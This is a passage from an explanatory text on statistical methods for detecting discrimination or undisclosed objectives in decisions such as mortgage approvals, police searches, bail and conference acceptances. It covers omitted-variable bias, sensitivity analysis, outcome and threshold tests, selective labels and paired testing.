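$$P(\text{denied}) = a + bG + dZ$$

and the analyst has no data on $Z$. The estimated gap between the groups will then be, on average,

$$\hat b = b + d\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the groups' average values of $Z$. If the equation has other controls, $\delta$ is the difference that remains after adjusting for them. The formula is exact for this additive equation and a rough guide for logistic regression.

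At the invented lender, for example, high debt raised the chance of denial by 40 percentage points, and 40 per cent of eastern applicants had high debt, compared with 25 per cent of western ones. Multiplying 0.40 by the difference of 0.15 gives 0.06, the whole 6-point gap between east and west.

A missing factor biases the estimate only if lenders use it and its average differs between the groups. If minority applicants are stronger on that factor, the bias is negative, and the regression will understate how much worse lenders treat them.

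### The Markup's analysis and the lenders' reply

In 2018 the journalist Emmanuel Martinez reported large racial gaps in mortgage denials. The industry replied that his data lacked three important factors: the ratio of debt to income, the ratio of loan to property value, and the credit score. The government then began publishing the first two. Martinez added these two factors and repeated the analysis for The Markup, a news organisation, in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021). He used 2,433,071 applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase mortgages, which have no government insurance. The equation had 17 variables, including race.

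Compared with white applicants, the odds ratio for denial was 1.8 for Black applicants, 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 for Latino applicants. In The Markup's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), the editor wrote that lenders were "40 to 80 percent more likely" to reject applicants of colour. This is fairly close, because lenders turned down few applicants for these loans. In similar data from Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 5.3 per cent of white applicants were denied. At that rate, an odds ratio of 1.8 means that denial is at most 73 per cent more likely, a gap of just under 4 percentage points.

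The wording is much less accurate for another of Martinez's results, that applicants with the heaviest debts were "45.6 times as likely" to be denied as those with healthy debt ratios. If lenders denied 5 per cent of the healthy group, this would imply a denial rate of 228 per cent for the most indebted group. The figure is an odds ratio, so the rate it implies is about 71 per cent.

The industry objected mainly that the analysis still lacked credit scores. In its *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association also objected to the missing credit histories and the exclusion of government-backed loans. One lender, Fairway, told Martinez that its own analysis had controlled for credit and found no statistically significant racial gaps.

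The objection about credit scores is strong. Martinez cites CFPB figures showing that, among applicants for a common type of conventional mortgage, the median score was 35 points lower for Black than for white applicants. Lenders use the score, so both parts of the omitted-variable formula are probably substantial. Martinez answered that the CFPB had found higher denial rates for people of colour even when it held credit scores constant. This suggests that the score does not explain the whole disparity, but it does not show how much of his odds ratio of 1.8 would remain if the score were included. Excluding government-backed loans is less of a problem, since it helps to keep the comparison to similar loans.

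Even with 2.4 million records, it was hard to draw conclusions about individual lenders. More than 5,500 lenders had reported data, but only 72 had the 5,000 applications that Martinez required. He obtained statistically significant results for 26 of them. The housing group would have only 800 applications to a single lender, far fewer than Martinez's minimum.

### Using a race-blind system to find missing factors

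Federal researchers can use a confidential version of the lending data that includes credit scores withheld from the public. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used this version for 2018 and 2019 and found that recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gaps in denials. Their 2024 working paper describes nearly 9 million applications that had gone through one of three automated underwriting systems. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, run two of these, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, runs the third. Each system recommends whether to accept an application, but the lender makes the final decision. Fair-lending rules forbid the systems from using race or neighbourhood.

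The table shows the gaps relative to white applicants, in percentage points. The first three rows cover the lenders' decisions, and the last covers the systems' recommendations.

| Decision and controls | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's denial, no controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lender's denial, controlling for the system's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lender's denial, controlling for the recommendation and full set of recorded factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
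| System's negative recommendation, controlling for recorded factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The recorded factors include the credit score, the debt and loan-to-value ratios, income, loan size, county, month and lender. Adding the recommendation widened the gap for Asian applicants, an example of a missing factor hiding a difference instead of creating one.

In the last row, Black applicants were 1.5 percentage points more likely to get a negative recommendation than white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The system had no data on race, so it must have been responding to something else in the applications that the researchers could not see, such as cash reserves. This is evidence that the researchers' data still omit relevant factors that differ by race.

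It does not show that these factors caused the remaining 2-point gap in lenders' decisions, because that estimate already controls for the recommendation. These factors would matter only if lenders applied stricter standards than the system did. To investigate this, Bhutta and colleagues measured how often each of the 100 largest lenders denied white applicants with given characteristics, which they called the lender's strictness. If minority applicants are weaker on unrecorded factors, strict lenders should have larger racial gaps even when they treat all applicants alike.

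Stricter lenders tended to have larger unexplained gaps. The correlation between strictness and the unexplained gap was 0.63 for Black applicants, 0.50 for Hispanic applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The gap for Black applicants averaged 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the least strict third. Strict lenders' loans also had fewer late payments than the borrowers' recorded characteristics would predict, so the lenders' extra requirements probably did pick up real risk. Bhutta and colleagues concluded that the remaining gaps of 1 to 2 points overstate the role of disparate treatment.

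The correlation could also arise without any missing factor, if bias at every lender made minority applicants 30 per cent more likely to be denied than white applicants. A lender that turns down 2 per cent of white applicants would then have a gap of 0.6 percentage points, and one that turns down 12 per cent would have a gap of 3.6 points, so the gap would rise with strictness. The evidence from the race-blind system makes missing factors more believable for Black applicants, but it shows almost no unexplained difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

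The explanation for those two groups may lie in the later stages of an application. Lenders often gave incomplete paperwork or unverified information as the reason for the extra denials, which could be legitimate or could reflect worse service. In survey data, Black borrowers were much more likely than similar white borrowers to report having to redo paperwork because of delays.

Bhutta and colleagues also looked at online lenders that automate more of the process, and found that the gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger there. It should have been smaller if prejudiced staff caused it, so the result counts against human prejudice as the main explanation. The result is weaker evidence against a hidden objective, since an automated model can have one without any prejudiced staff.

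### How strong a missing factor would have to be

Researchers use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain a result. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at the federal agency that supervises national banks, applied it to the confidential mortgage data for 2018 and 2019.

The study covered 4.1 million applications for standard 30-year home-purchase loans. The gap between Black and white denial rates was 8.4 percentage points without controls and 3.2 points after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratios. Comparing applicants at the same lender reduced it to 2.7 points. That is close to the 2.0 points in Bhutta and colleagues' study, but the relative gaps differ considerably. The white denial rate was 5.3 per cent in this study and 8 per cent in theirs, so Black applicants were about 50 per cent more likely than white applicants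 to be denied in this study and 25 per cent more likely in theirs.

For the sensitivity analysis they used a method developed by Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett. It describes a missing factor by two numbers, both calculated after accounting for the existing controls:

- the share of the remaining variation in denials that the factor would explain
- the share of the remaining variation in group membership that it would explain

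These correspond to the two parts of the omitted-variable formula. For Hispanic applicants, a factor that explained 2.29 per cent of each would reduce the estimated gap to zero. A factor that explained less of one could have the same effect if it explained enough of the other, because the effect depends roughly on the product of the two shares. That product has to reach about 0.05 per cent to remove the Hispanic gap.

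Lewis-Faupel and Tenev used the credit score as a benchmark to judge whether 2.29 per cent is large. The score explains 4.52 per cent of the remaining variation in denials and 0.74 per cent of the remaining variation in Hispanic ethnicity. The product of these shares is about 0.03 per cent, so a missing factor exactly as strong as the credit score could not explain the whole gap. A factor twice as strong on both measures would give a product of about 0.13 per cent, which is more than enough. The result for Black applicants was similar, but for Asian applicants even a factor three times as strong as the credit score could not explain the whole gap.

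Few single facts about an applicant are likely to matter twice as much as the credit score. But lenders consider many things that the data lack, including cash reserves, employment history and the details of past debts, and their effects could add up. The analysis also concerns the entire gap. A weaker factor could still explain half of it, which is consistent with Bhutta and colleagues' finding that missing factors explain at least some of the difference. The gap in interest rates was much more sensitive to missing factors. For Black borrowers, one as strong as the credit score would eliminate it.

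### Controls that hide the objective

Controlling for everything in the file to avoid omitted-variable bias can cause the opposite error, included-variable bias, where a control absorbs the effect the auditor is looking for. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a 1971 Supreme Court case. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shown a smaller racial gap, but only because it treated the unjustified requirement as legitimate.

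The housing group could make the same mistake. If it suspects that the lender avoids certain districts, controlling for the district will remove most of the evidence. If the lender prefers borrowers who pay high fees, and fees vary with loan size, controlling for loan size may conceal part of that preference. Martinez's equation included the white share of each neighbourhood's population, so if lenders were reluctant to lend in minority neighbourhoods, some of the effect would have shown up in that variable instead of in the estimate for race. Omitting credit scores could have made his estimates too high, and controlling for the neighbourhood could have made them too low.

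Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression for cases where the decision-maker has a clear and measurable aim. The analyst first uses all the available information to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance of default, and then regresses the decision on group membership and estimated risk, with no other controls. A diploma or a district therefore counts only to the extent that it helps predict risk. Finally, the analyst tests how sensitive the results are to information that the decision-maker had and the analyst did not.

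They tried this on 2.2 million police stops in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon, so the aim of a frisk is clear, and the records show whether they found one. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of black people and 58 per cent of Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for both minority groups as for white people. Controlling for every recorded factor reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Adjusting only for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon gave substantially larger disparities than controlling for every factor.

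To check which method was right, Jung and colleagues tested both on artificial data with known disparities. The simulated officers ignored race but responded to other circumstances in ways that did not match the risk. Among people with the same risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. The regression with every control showed almost no difference, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures.

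Both regressions were correct in a sense. As the first indicated, the simulated decisions did not respond directly to race, but they also did not follow risk, which put minorities at a disadvantage. An auditor looking for an undisclosed objective is usually more interested in the failure to follow risk. The same method can test for a suspected aim instead of race. The housing group could regress approvals on predicted default risk and expected fees. If fees still predicted approval among applicants with the same predicted risk, concern for repayment alone would not explain the decisions, unless the lender had misjudged the risks or had better information about them.

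The group would need repayment records for this. Selective labels can also distort the risk estimates. For example, if officers frisked the people who behaved most suspiciously, and the records do not describe that behaviour, a model trained on those cases will overestimate everyone else's risk. Jung and colleagues' *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a newer version of the paper, includes a sensitivity analysis that gives upper and lower limits for the true disparity. The limits depend on how far the estimated risks are from the true ones on average.

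### Prices of guaranteed loans

Sometimes an auditor can find decisions for which the missing factor should not matter. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace did this with interest rates on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as described in NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019). The lender pays a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, and in return it is protected if the borrower defaults. The risk of default therefore gives a lender no reason to charge different rates to two borrowers with the same score and ratio, whatever else it knows about them.

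The fee schedule specifies exactly which controls belong in the equation, which addresses both kinds of bias, at least for default. The researcher doesn't need to collect every fact about the borrower or argue about which facts are legitimate.

Bartlett and colleagues found that African-American and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than comparable borrowers on home-purchase loans, and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the first gap is about $158 in the first year of a $200,000 loan. They estimated the total cost to these borrowers at $765 million a year. Lenders that used algorithms instead of face-to-face meetings also charged these borrowers 5.3 basis points more on purchase loans.

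They concluded that the pattern was consistent with lenders charging more where they had little competition, or identifying borrowers who were unlikely to shop around. If a lender said that its prices reflected risk, either would be an undisclosed objective. This is one of the few lending studies to propose a specific aim as well as report a difference between groups, and it does so by ruling out the main innocent explanation.

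They argued that discrimination in approvals must instead come from the human bias of loan officers, because turning down a profitable loan that someone else has guaranteed loses money. They found a gap in rejections at face-to-face lenders but none at algorithmic ones. This evidence is weaker, because Bhutta and colleagues point out that the denial estimates in the published version do not adjust for credit scores, and they found a larger gap for Black applicants at online lenders in their own data.

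The main objection to the price result is that groups may differ in how often they buy discount points, which are optional upfront fees that lower the interest rate. Suppose a point lowers the rate by 25 basis points, and half of white borrowers buy one but only a fifth of minority borrowers do. Minority borrowers' average rate will be 7.5 basis points higher even if the lender offers everyone the same terms. The guarantee rules out default as an explanation for the gap, but not borrowers' own choices. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev report that Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo made this argument in 2021, attributing apparent price gaps in FHA loan data to differences in how often groups paid for points.

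Lewis-Faupel and Tenev looked only at borrowers who bought no points and still found gaps of 2.5 basis points for Black borrowers and 3.2 for Hispanic borrowers at the same lender. But people who decline points may have received different offers from those who buy them. David Zhang and Paul Willen argued in 2021 that borrowers' choices cannot fully explain the gaps, and that part of the difference comes from the menus of rates and points that lenders offer. Public mortgage records show the rate and points a borrower accepted, but not the other combinations on the menu.

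## Tests that compare the results of decisions

The outcome test, which Gary Becker proposed in 1957, avoids much of the dispute over missing factors because it compares repayment instead of approval rates. A lender that holds eastern applicants to a higher standard than western ones will approve only the safest easterners, so its eastern borrowers should default less often. If borrowers from both districts default equally often, the lender probably used the same standard for both, even if it approved far fewer easterners.

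The auditor needs only the district of each approved borrower and whether that borrower repaid. The auditor doesn't need to know what the lender looked at, because the repayments already reflect it. If the lender checks cash reserves, for example, this affects which borrowers it approves and therefore how many repay.

Researchers have also widely used the test to study police searches, which count as successful if the officer finds contraband such as drugs or weapons. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

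### Average borrowers and marginal borrowers

Suppose the lender approves anyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent, whatever group they belong to. Its approved borrowers are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers with a 2% risk | 80% | 20% |
| Share of borrowers with a 9% risk | 20% | 80% |
| Average default rate | 3.4% | 7.6% |

Group A defaults less than half as often, so an auditor using Becker's test would wrongly conclude that the lender demanded more of group A, when it applied the same standard to both groups. This is the problem of infra-marginality. The lender's standard is visible only among the people it barely approved, but each group's average also includes everyone who passed easily.

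The test can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. If the lender lowered the cut-off for group B to 9.5 per cent, it would be treating group B more harshly. But the borrowers in the table would all still qualify, so group B would still default at 7.6 per cent and the auditor would still accuse the lender of discriminating against group A.

Knowles, Persico and Todd argued in 2001 that infra-marginality would not arise in police searches, because drivers adjust to the risk of a search until the success rate equals the officers' threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes critics' objection that this argument requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. The argument would be even harder to apply to mortgages, since few applicants know how a lender's model will score them.

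### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues instead tried to estimate the thresholds directly. In their model, an officer judges how likely a stopped driver is to be carrying contraband and searches if the probability is above a threshold. Each racial group in each police department has three unknowns: the average probability, how widely the probabilities are spread, and the threshold. The records supply only two numbers for each group in each department, the share of stopped drivers who were searched and the share of searches that found contraband.

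To make up the difference, they assumed that the average and the spread each combine an effect of race that is the same in every department with an effect of department that is the same for every race. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, which is fewer than the 800 rates the records supply. They also assumed that the probabilities follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves.

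They applied the method to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that succeeded | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of Black and white drivers succeeded at similar rates, but the estimated search thresholds for the two groups are far apart. Searches of Asian drivers succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, which suggests discrimination against Asian drivers under a simple outcome test, but the estimated thresholds for these two groups are similar.

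In Raleigh, 16 per cent of searches of Black drivers succeeded, against 13 per cent of searches of white drivers. By Becker's test, the police were discriminating against white drivers. The threshold model indicated discrimination against Black drivers instead, with an estimated search threshold of 6 per cent for them and 9 per cent for white drivers. Under this model, the higher success rate was due to a larger group of Black drivers who were very likely to be carrying contraband. Simoiu and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the records, where stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on seeing suspected contraband. They also argued that discrimination against white drivers would conflict with earlier research. That argument is less useful to an auditor of a new system, who may have no earlier research.

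The estimated thresholds depend heavily on the model's assumptions. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes the threshold test, which Goel helped develop, as sensitive to the exact form of the model, and notes that the data alone do not identify its estimates. The housing group would be comparing only two groups, east and west, so the unknowns would outnumber the observed rates by two, however many branches the lender has. The answer would then depend partly on what the analyst assumed about the thresholds before seeing any data.

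A threshold may also vary for an innocent reason. Simoiu and colleagues give the example of officers who search more readily at night. If the police stop more Black drivers at night, Black drivers will face a lower average threshold even if officers ignore race. Researchers are still developing the method, and *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) proposes a version for changing environments.

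### Comparing borrowers at the margin

Another solution is to find the marginal cases. Suppose a lender assigns applications to two loan officers at random, and each receives 1,000 from the west. The strict officer approves 700, and 21 of those borrowers default. The lenient officer approves 800, and 31 default. Because the two groups of applicants are alike on average, the extra 100 approvals account for the extra 10 defaults. These marginal borrowers default at a rate of 10 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for all the lenient officer's borrowers. The auditor can repeat the calculation for the east and compare the marginal rates. The method assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would.

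Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) used this approach to test for racial bias among bail judges. They compared rates of pretrial misconduct among Black and white defendants whom a slightly stricter judge would have detained. In *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) argued that these rates may not reveal bias even if measured perfectly. The test works if the judge cares only about misconduct and perhaps race, but it can fail if the judge also cares about something the researcher cannot see, such as whether the defendant would lose a job if detained.

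A lending example shows why. Suppose the lender dislikes applications that take a lot of staff time, and approves an applicant only if

$$\text{default risk in per cent} \le 12 - h$$

where $h$ is the hours of work required. Complicated applications are also riskier. The risk is $2h$ per cent in the west and $2h + 3$ per cent in the east. The marginal western applicant takes 4 hours and has a risk of 8 per cent, while the marginal eastern applicant takes 3 hours and has a risk of 9 per cent. The auditor would conclude that the lender holds westerners to a stricter standard, although it applies the same formula in both districts. This can happen even if applications from both districts take the same time on average.

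Canay and colleagues also derived a way to check the assumption. If judges care only about misconduct and race, more lenient judges should have riskier marginal defendants. In the 2018 study, however, the marginal misconduct rate looked roughly flat for Black defendants as leniency increased, and may have fallen for white defendants. They took this as a sign that the assumption was wrong, though they did not run a formal test.

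Their objection weakens a claim of racial bias more than a claim that the lender has some other aim, since the lender in the example did have an aim besides repayment, which was to save staff time. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) argues that marginal tests can reject the claim that a decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction of the outcome it is supposed to consider. An auditor checking a stated objective wants to test that claim, but mistaken predictions could also lead to a rejection.

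Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used random assignment differently, to compare how often judges released Black and white defendants who had the same potential for misconduct. Suppose that 20 out of 100 defendants in a group would commit misconduct if released. A judge releases 70 of the 100, and 7 of those released commit misconduct. The judge has therefore released 35 per cent of those who would commit misconduct and 79 per cent of those who would not. The researcher can calculate the same two percentages for the other group and compare them without knowing any other facts about the defendants.

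The figure of 20 is hard to find because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done. It could be estimated from the cases of a judge who released almost everyone, but New York City had no such judge, so the study extrapolated from the most lenient ones. White defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap, or 62 per cent, remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The method does not require a model of how judges think, but it depends on the extrapolation and on having the right legal objective.

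It can also detect when a judge uses race as an accurate clue to misconduct, which outcome tests miss. If such a judge releases everyone below the same estimated risk, marginal defendants of both races will have the same misconduct rate, so the judge will pass the outcome test despite using a forbidden factor. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of this use of race as well as of racial bias.

Like Rambachan's limits on missing outcomes, both approaches are hard to apply to a lender that uses a single model. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull) adapts the same researchers' approach to algorithms that recommend bail decisions. It shows that an auditor needs only the average qualification of each racial group and, within each group, how closely the algorithm's recommendations follow qualification. Estimating these figures still requires a source of variation,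 such as human judges who differ in leniency.

### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel proposed a test that needs much less data, just the approval and repayment rates for each group. It finds discrimination against a group only if the lender approves that group less often and the group's approved borrowers repay more often. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent cut-off, group A repaid more often. If the lender also approved group A more often, the test would be inconclusive rather than falsely indicating discrimination.

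The guarantee depends on a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Among applicants with the same chance of repaying, the share who belong to group A must either only rise or only fall as that chance increases. In practice, the condition tends to hold when the lender can distinguish good risks from bad ones about equally well in both groups.

Under this condition, one group is the better risk at any cut-off, meaning that a larger share of its members clear it and those who do repay more often. If both groups faced the same cut-off, that group would have both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate. A group with a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate must therefore have faced a stricter cut-off, because a more lenient one would have raised its approval rate and lowered its repayment rate.

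When the condition fails, both tests can agree and be wrong. Simoiu and colleagues constructed an example in which police search 71 per cent of red drivers and 64 per cent of blue drivers. The searches succeed 39 per cent of the time for red drivers and 44 per cent for blue drivers, so both tests indicate discrimination against red drivers. The tests are right if these rates come from thresholds of 30 per cent for red drivers and 35 per cent for blue drivers. But the same rates could also come from thresholds of 30 per cent for red drivers and 25 per cent for blue drivers, which would mean that police discriminate against blue drivers. In that case, officers can tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones more easily.

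Something similar could happen in lending if a model had long credit histories for western applicants and short ones for eastern applicants. Its risk estimates would then vary more among western applicants. Gaebler and Goel note that a decision-maker could also make the condition fail by deliberately ignoring useful information about one group, as lenders did in redlining.

To see how often the condition holds, they estimated risks in four datasets, covering loans from an online platform, law school applicants, defendants awaiting trial and people stopped by police. It held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of thresholds for the two groups. The combined test was almost always inconclusive when the thresholds were equal, and when it did indicate discrimination, it almost always identified the right group. It was inconclusive more often when the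 groups had very different average risks. The ordinary outcome test often found discrimination where there was none, or against the group that was favoured.

These results are encouraging because they show that modest failures of the condition do little harm. But the simulated decision-makers acted on the same risk estimates that the researchers used to judge them, so the simulations do not show how the test performs when a lender has mistaken beliefs or cares about a different outcome.

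Gaebler and Goel also applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive at nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies had discriminated against white people relative to Black people. Gaebler and Goel point out that many earlier studies, including work on government-insured mortgages in the 1990s, reported outcomes without the decision rates that the combined test requires.

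### The conference study

Auditors can rarely see what happened to rejected cases. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) found an exception in the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers score each paper without being told who wrote it, and an area chair then decides whether to accept it.

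The study covered 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025. To reduce infra-marginality, Ibrahim and colleagues focused on 10,416 papers with scores near the level where acceptance and rejection were equally likely. Even among these, the acceptance rate ranged from about 12 per cent at the lowest scores to 86 per cent at the highest, so many of the decisions were not marginal.

They split the submissions into two halves. In both, papers without an author from a top-25 computer science institution were less likely to be accepted than other papers with the same scores, by 0.5 percentage points in one half and 1.6 in the other. The evidence for this gap was weak at first, because randomly shuffling the institutional labels produced gaps at least as large 67 per cent of the time in one half and 20 per cent in the other. They then examined 5,486 borderline papers from 2026, which they had not collected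 when they registered their plan. The gap there was 2.8 points, and shuffling produced one that large only about 3 per cent of the time.

Almost all of the 2019–2025 gap came from papers that their authors had posted online before the decision, so area chairs could find out who wrote them. The gap was 3.4 points for these papers and 0.2 points for the rest. This suggests area chairs responded to the authors' institutions, but authors choose whether to post their papers, and those who do may differ in other ways.

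If area chairs demanded more of authors from less prestigious institutions, the papers they accepted from those authors should later do better than other accepted papers. The papers they rejected from those authors should also do better than other rejected papers, because some would have deserved acceptance. Ibrahim and colleagues measured citations, two kinds of novelty, and how far each paper displaced earlier work. For rejected papers, they also recorded the standing of the journal or conference that eventually published them. They compared papers by institution, country and the authors' inferred gender on four measures for accepted papers and five for rejected ones, making 27 tests. They registered all the tests in advance, although they had already seen the citation results for accepted papers.

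None of the 27 tests produced the combination of results needed to conclude that a group had faced a higher standard. Among papers with the same scores, those from less prestigious institutions received slightly fewer citations, by 0.07 standard deviations for accepted papers and about 0.10 for rejected ones. The comparison by country shows why it helps to require two tests to agree. Accepted papers from outside the rich Western countries received more citations, which would be evidence of discrimination under an ordinary outcome test. But at equal scores, the conference accepted papers from outside those countries at a slightly higher rate, so the combined test did not support that conclusion.

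The null result does not rule out unequal standards. Ten of the tests had no usable margin of error, including both tests of citations by gender, so the gender comparison is inconclusive. Papers from famous institutions may attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere, which could hide a higher standard for everyone else. The study adjusted for authors' earlier citations, but that may not remove the whole advantage. The researchers found a later published version of only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. Under the most extreme assumptions about the rest, the difference in citations between rejected papers could be anywhere from 0.42 standard deviations against less prestigious institutions to 0.30 in their favour.

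Area chairs may also have used the institution as an accurate clue to quality. That would produce a gap in acceptance rates but no difference in later success at the margin. It would also defeat the purpose of anonymous review. Ibrahim and colleagues say this is consistent with their results, but they could not show that any area chair had done it.

### When outcomes are missing

The conference study could follow rejected papers because authors usually submit them elsewhere. Loan records are a more typical case of selective labels because they include outcomes only for approved applicants. Becker's basic test can still work with these records, since it compares approved borrowers. But an auditor has to account for the missing outcomes to find out whether the lender rejected people who would have repaid, or whether a different rule would have been more accurate.

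Suppose the lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 28 default. If none of the 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants is 2.8 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 32.8 per cent. Without further assumptions, the records are consistent with any rate in between. If the auditor can justify assuming that rejected applicants would have been one to three times as likely to default as approved ones, the range narrows to between 4.0 and 6.4 per cent.

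In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use bounds of this kind to compare a lender's rule with every other possible rule based on the same information. They measure accuracy by how often a rule makes the wrong decision for each group, and fairness by how similar the groups' approval rates are. They then check whether the missing outcomes could have any values that would make the current rule impossible to improve on. If not, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

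Finding such an alternative would show the housing group that the lender could have predicted repayment better for everyone without widening the gap in approvals. Neither accuracy nor fairness would then explain the lender's choice of rule, though incompetence still might. Liu and colleagues were still developing software and applications to real data in October 2026. They also give a more precise method, but it assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk, which may be false if the lender had private information.

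Average default rates can also hide rare but very large losses. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds on the average loss in the worst cases when some outcomes are missing, and shows how to rank the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. A lender could use this ranking to choose which normally rejected applicants to approve as an experiment, but an auditor who has only the records must wait for the lender to do so.

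### Choosing which outcome to compare

All of these tests require the auditor to decide what counts as a good result. In bail decisions the law provides an answer, but researchers still have to interpret it. Arnold and colleagues define misconduct to include both missed court dates and new arrests, and report that their main finding holds under different definitions. Rambachan's test of New York judges considered only missed court dates. Conference papers have no agreed measure of quality, so Ibrahim and colleagues used five.

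The choice of which outcome to compare can change the result. Suppose the lender loses 90 on every default, earns 10 on a repaid western loan and earns 20 on a repaid eastern loan because eastern borrowers pay higher fees. If it seeks only profit, it will accept a default risk of up to 10 per cent in the west and 18.2 per cent in the east. An auditor comparing marginal default rates would conclude that the lender held western applicants to a stricter standard, while one comparing profits would find no difference, because the marginal loan breaks even in both districts.

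If the lender had claimed that its objective was repayment, the difference in default rates would be evidence against that claim, as long as its predictions were accurate. The equal profits would then suggest that it was pursuing profit. An auditor could repeat the comparison with several possible outcomes to see which are equal at the margin, though more than one might be. The records may also omit the right outcome. For example, auditors of a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs needed data on the patients' health to see the problem, and a platform that ranks offers may keep its commissions private.

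Some hidden objectives have no later outcome to measure. If the lender only wants to keep its money out of certain districts, it achieves that aim as soon as it rejects an application from one of them.

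## Paired tests and other field experiments

If a lender only wants to keep its money out of certain districts, there is no later outcome to compare, but a paired test could still expose it. A housing group would send the lender two applicants with the same income, debts and credit history, one buying in the west of the city and the other in the east, and compare the lender's answers. Because the group chooses the applicants' financial details, a credit score missing from the records cannot explain a difference in the answers.

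A paired test requires submitting new cases, so it needs query access and cannot be part of a records-only audit. An auditor with only records may still find near-identical cases in the file that can partly stand in for a pair of testers.

### How a paired test works

Researchers have often used paired tests in housing, where testers ask an agent about a home for rent or sale. Ross's *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* describes the procedure for one of HUD's national studies. Staff drew a random sample of newspaper advertisements each week. For each advertisement, a local coordinator chose a white tester and a minority tester of the same sex and similar age. Both were assigned an income, a job and a family that suited the home. They visited the agent separately, one to six hours apart for a rental. Each filled in a standard form within an hour of the visit, without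 knowing what had happened to the other, and a third person later compared the forms.

Suppose the housing group sends 100 pairs to the lender's branches to ask for a quote on a loan, with these results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both testers got a quote, or neither did | 70 |
| Only the western tester got a quote | 20 |
| Only the eastern tester got a quote | 10 |

The gross measure is the share of pairs in which the western tester did better, here 20 per cent. The net measure subtracts the share in which the eastern tester did better, leaving 10 percentage points.

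The gross measure probably overstates discrimination, because some of the 20 differences will be accidents, such as the eastern tester meeting a busier loan officer. The net measure uses the 10 pairs that went the other way to estimate how many were accidents. That works only if no loan officer treated western testers worse because of their district. If loan officers did so in 4 of those 10 pairs, only 6 were accidents, and discrimination against eastern testers accounts for about 14 of the 20 pairs instead of 10.

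Ross describes measuring chance differences directly by sending three testers, two of them from the same group. If one western tester does better than the other in 6 tests out of 100, the district cannot be the reason, so the group running the tests can subtract 6 from 20.

Chance could also produce the net gap. If each of the 30 unequal pairs were decided by a coin toss, they would split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10 per cent of the time. On their own, these 100 pairs would be weak evidence against the lender.

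### The national housing studies

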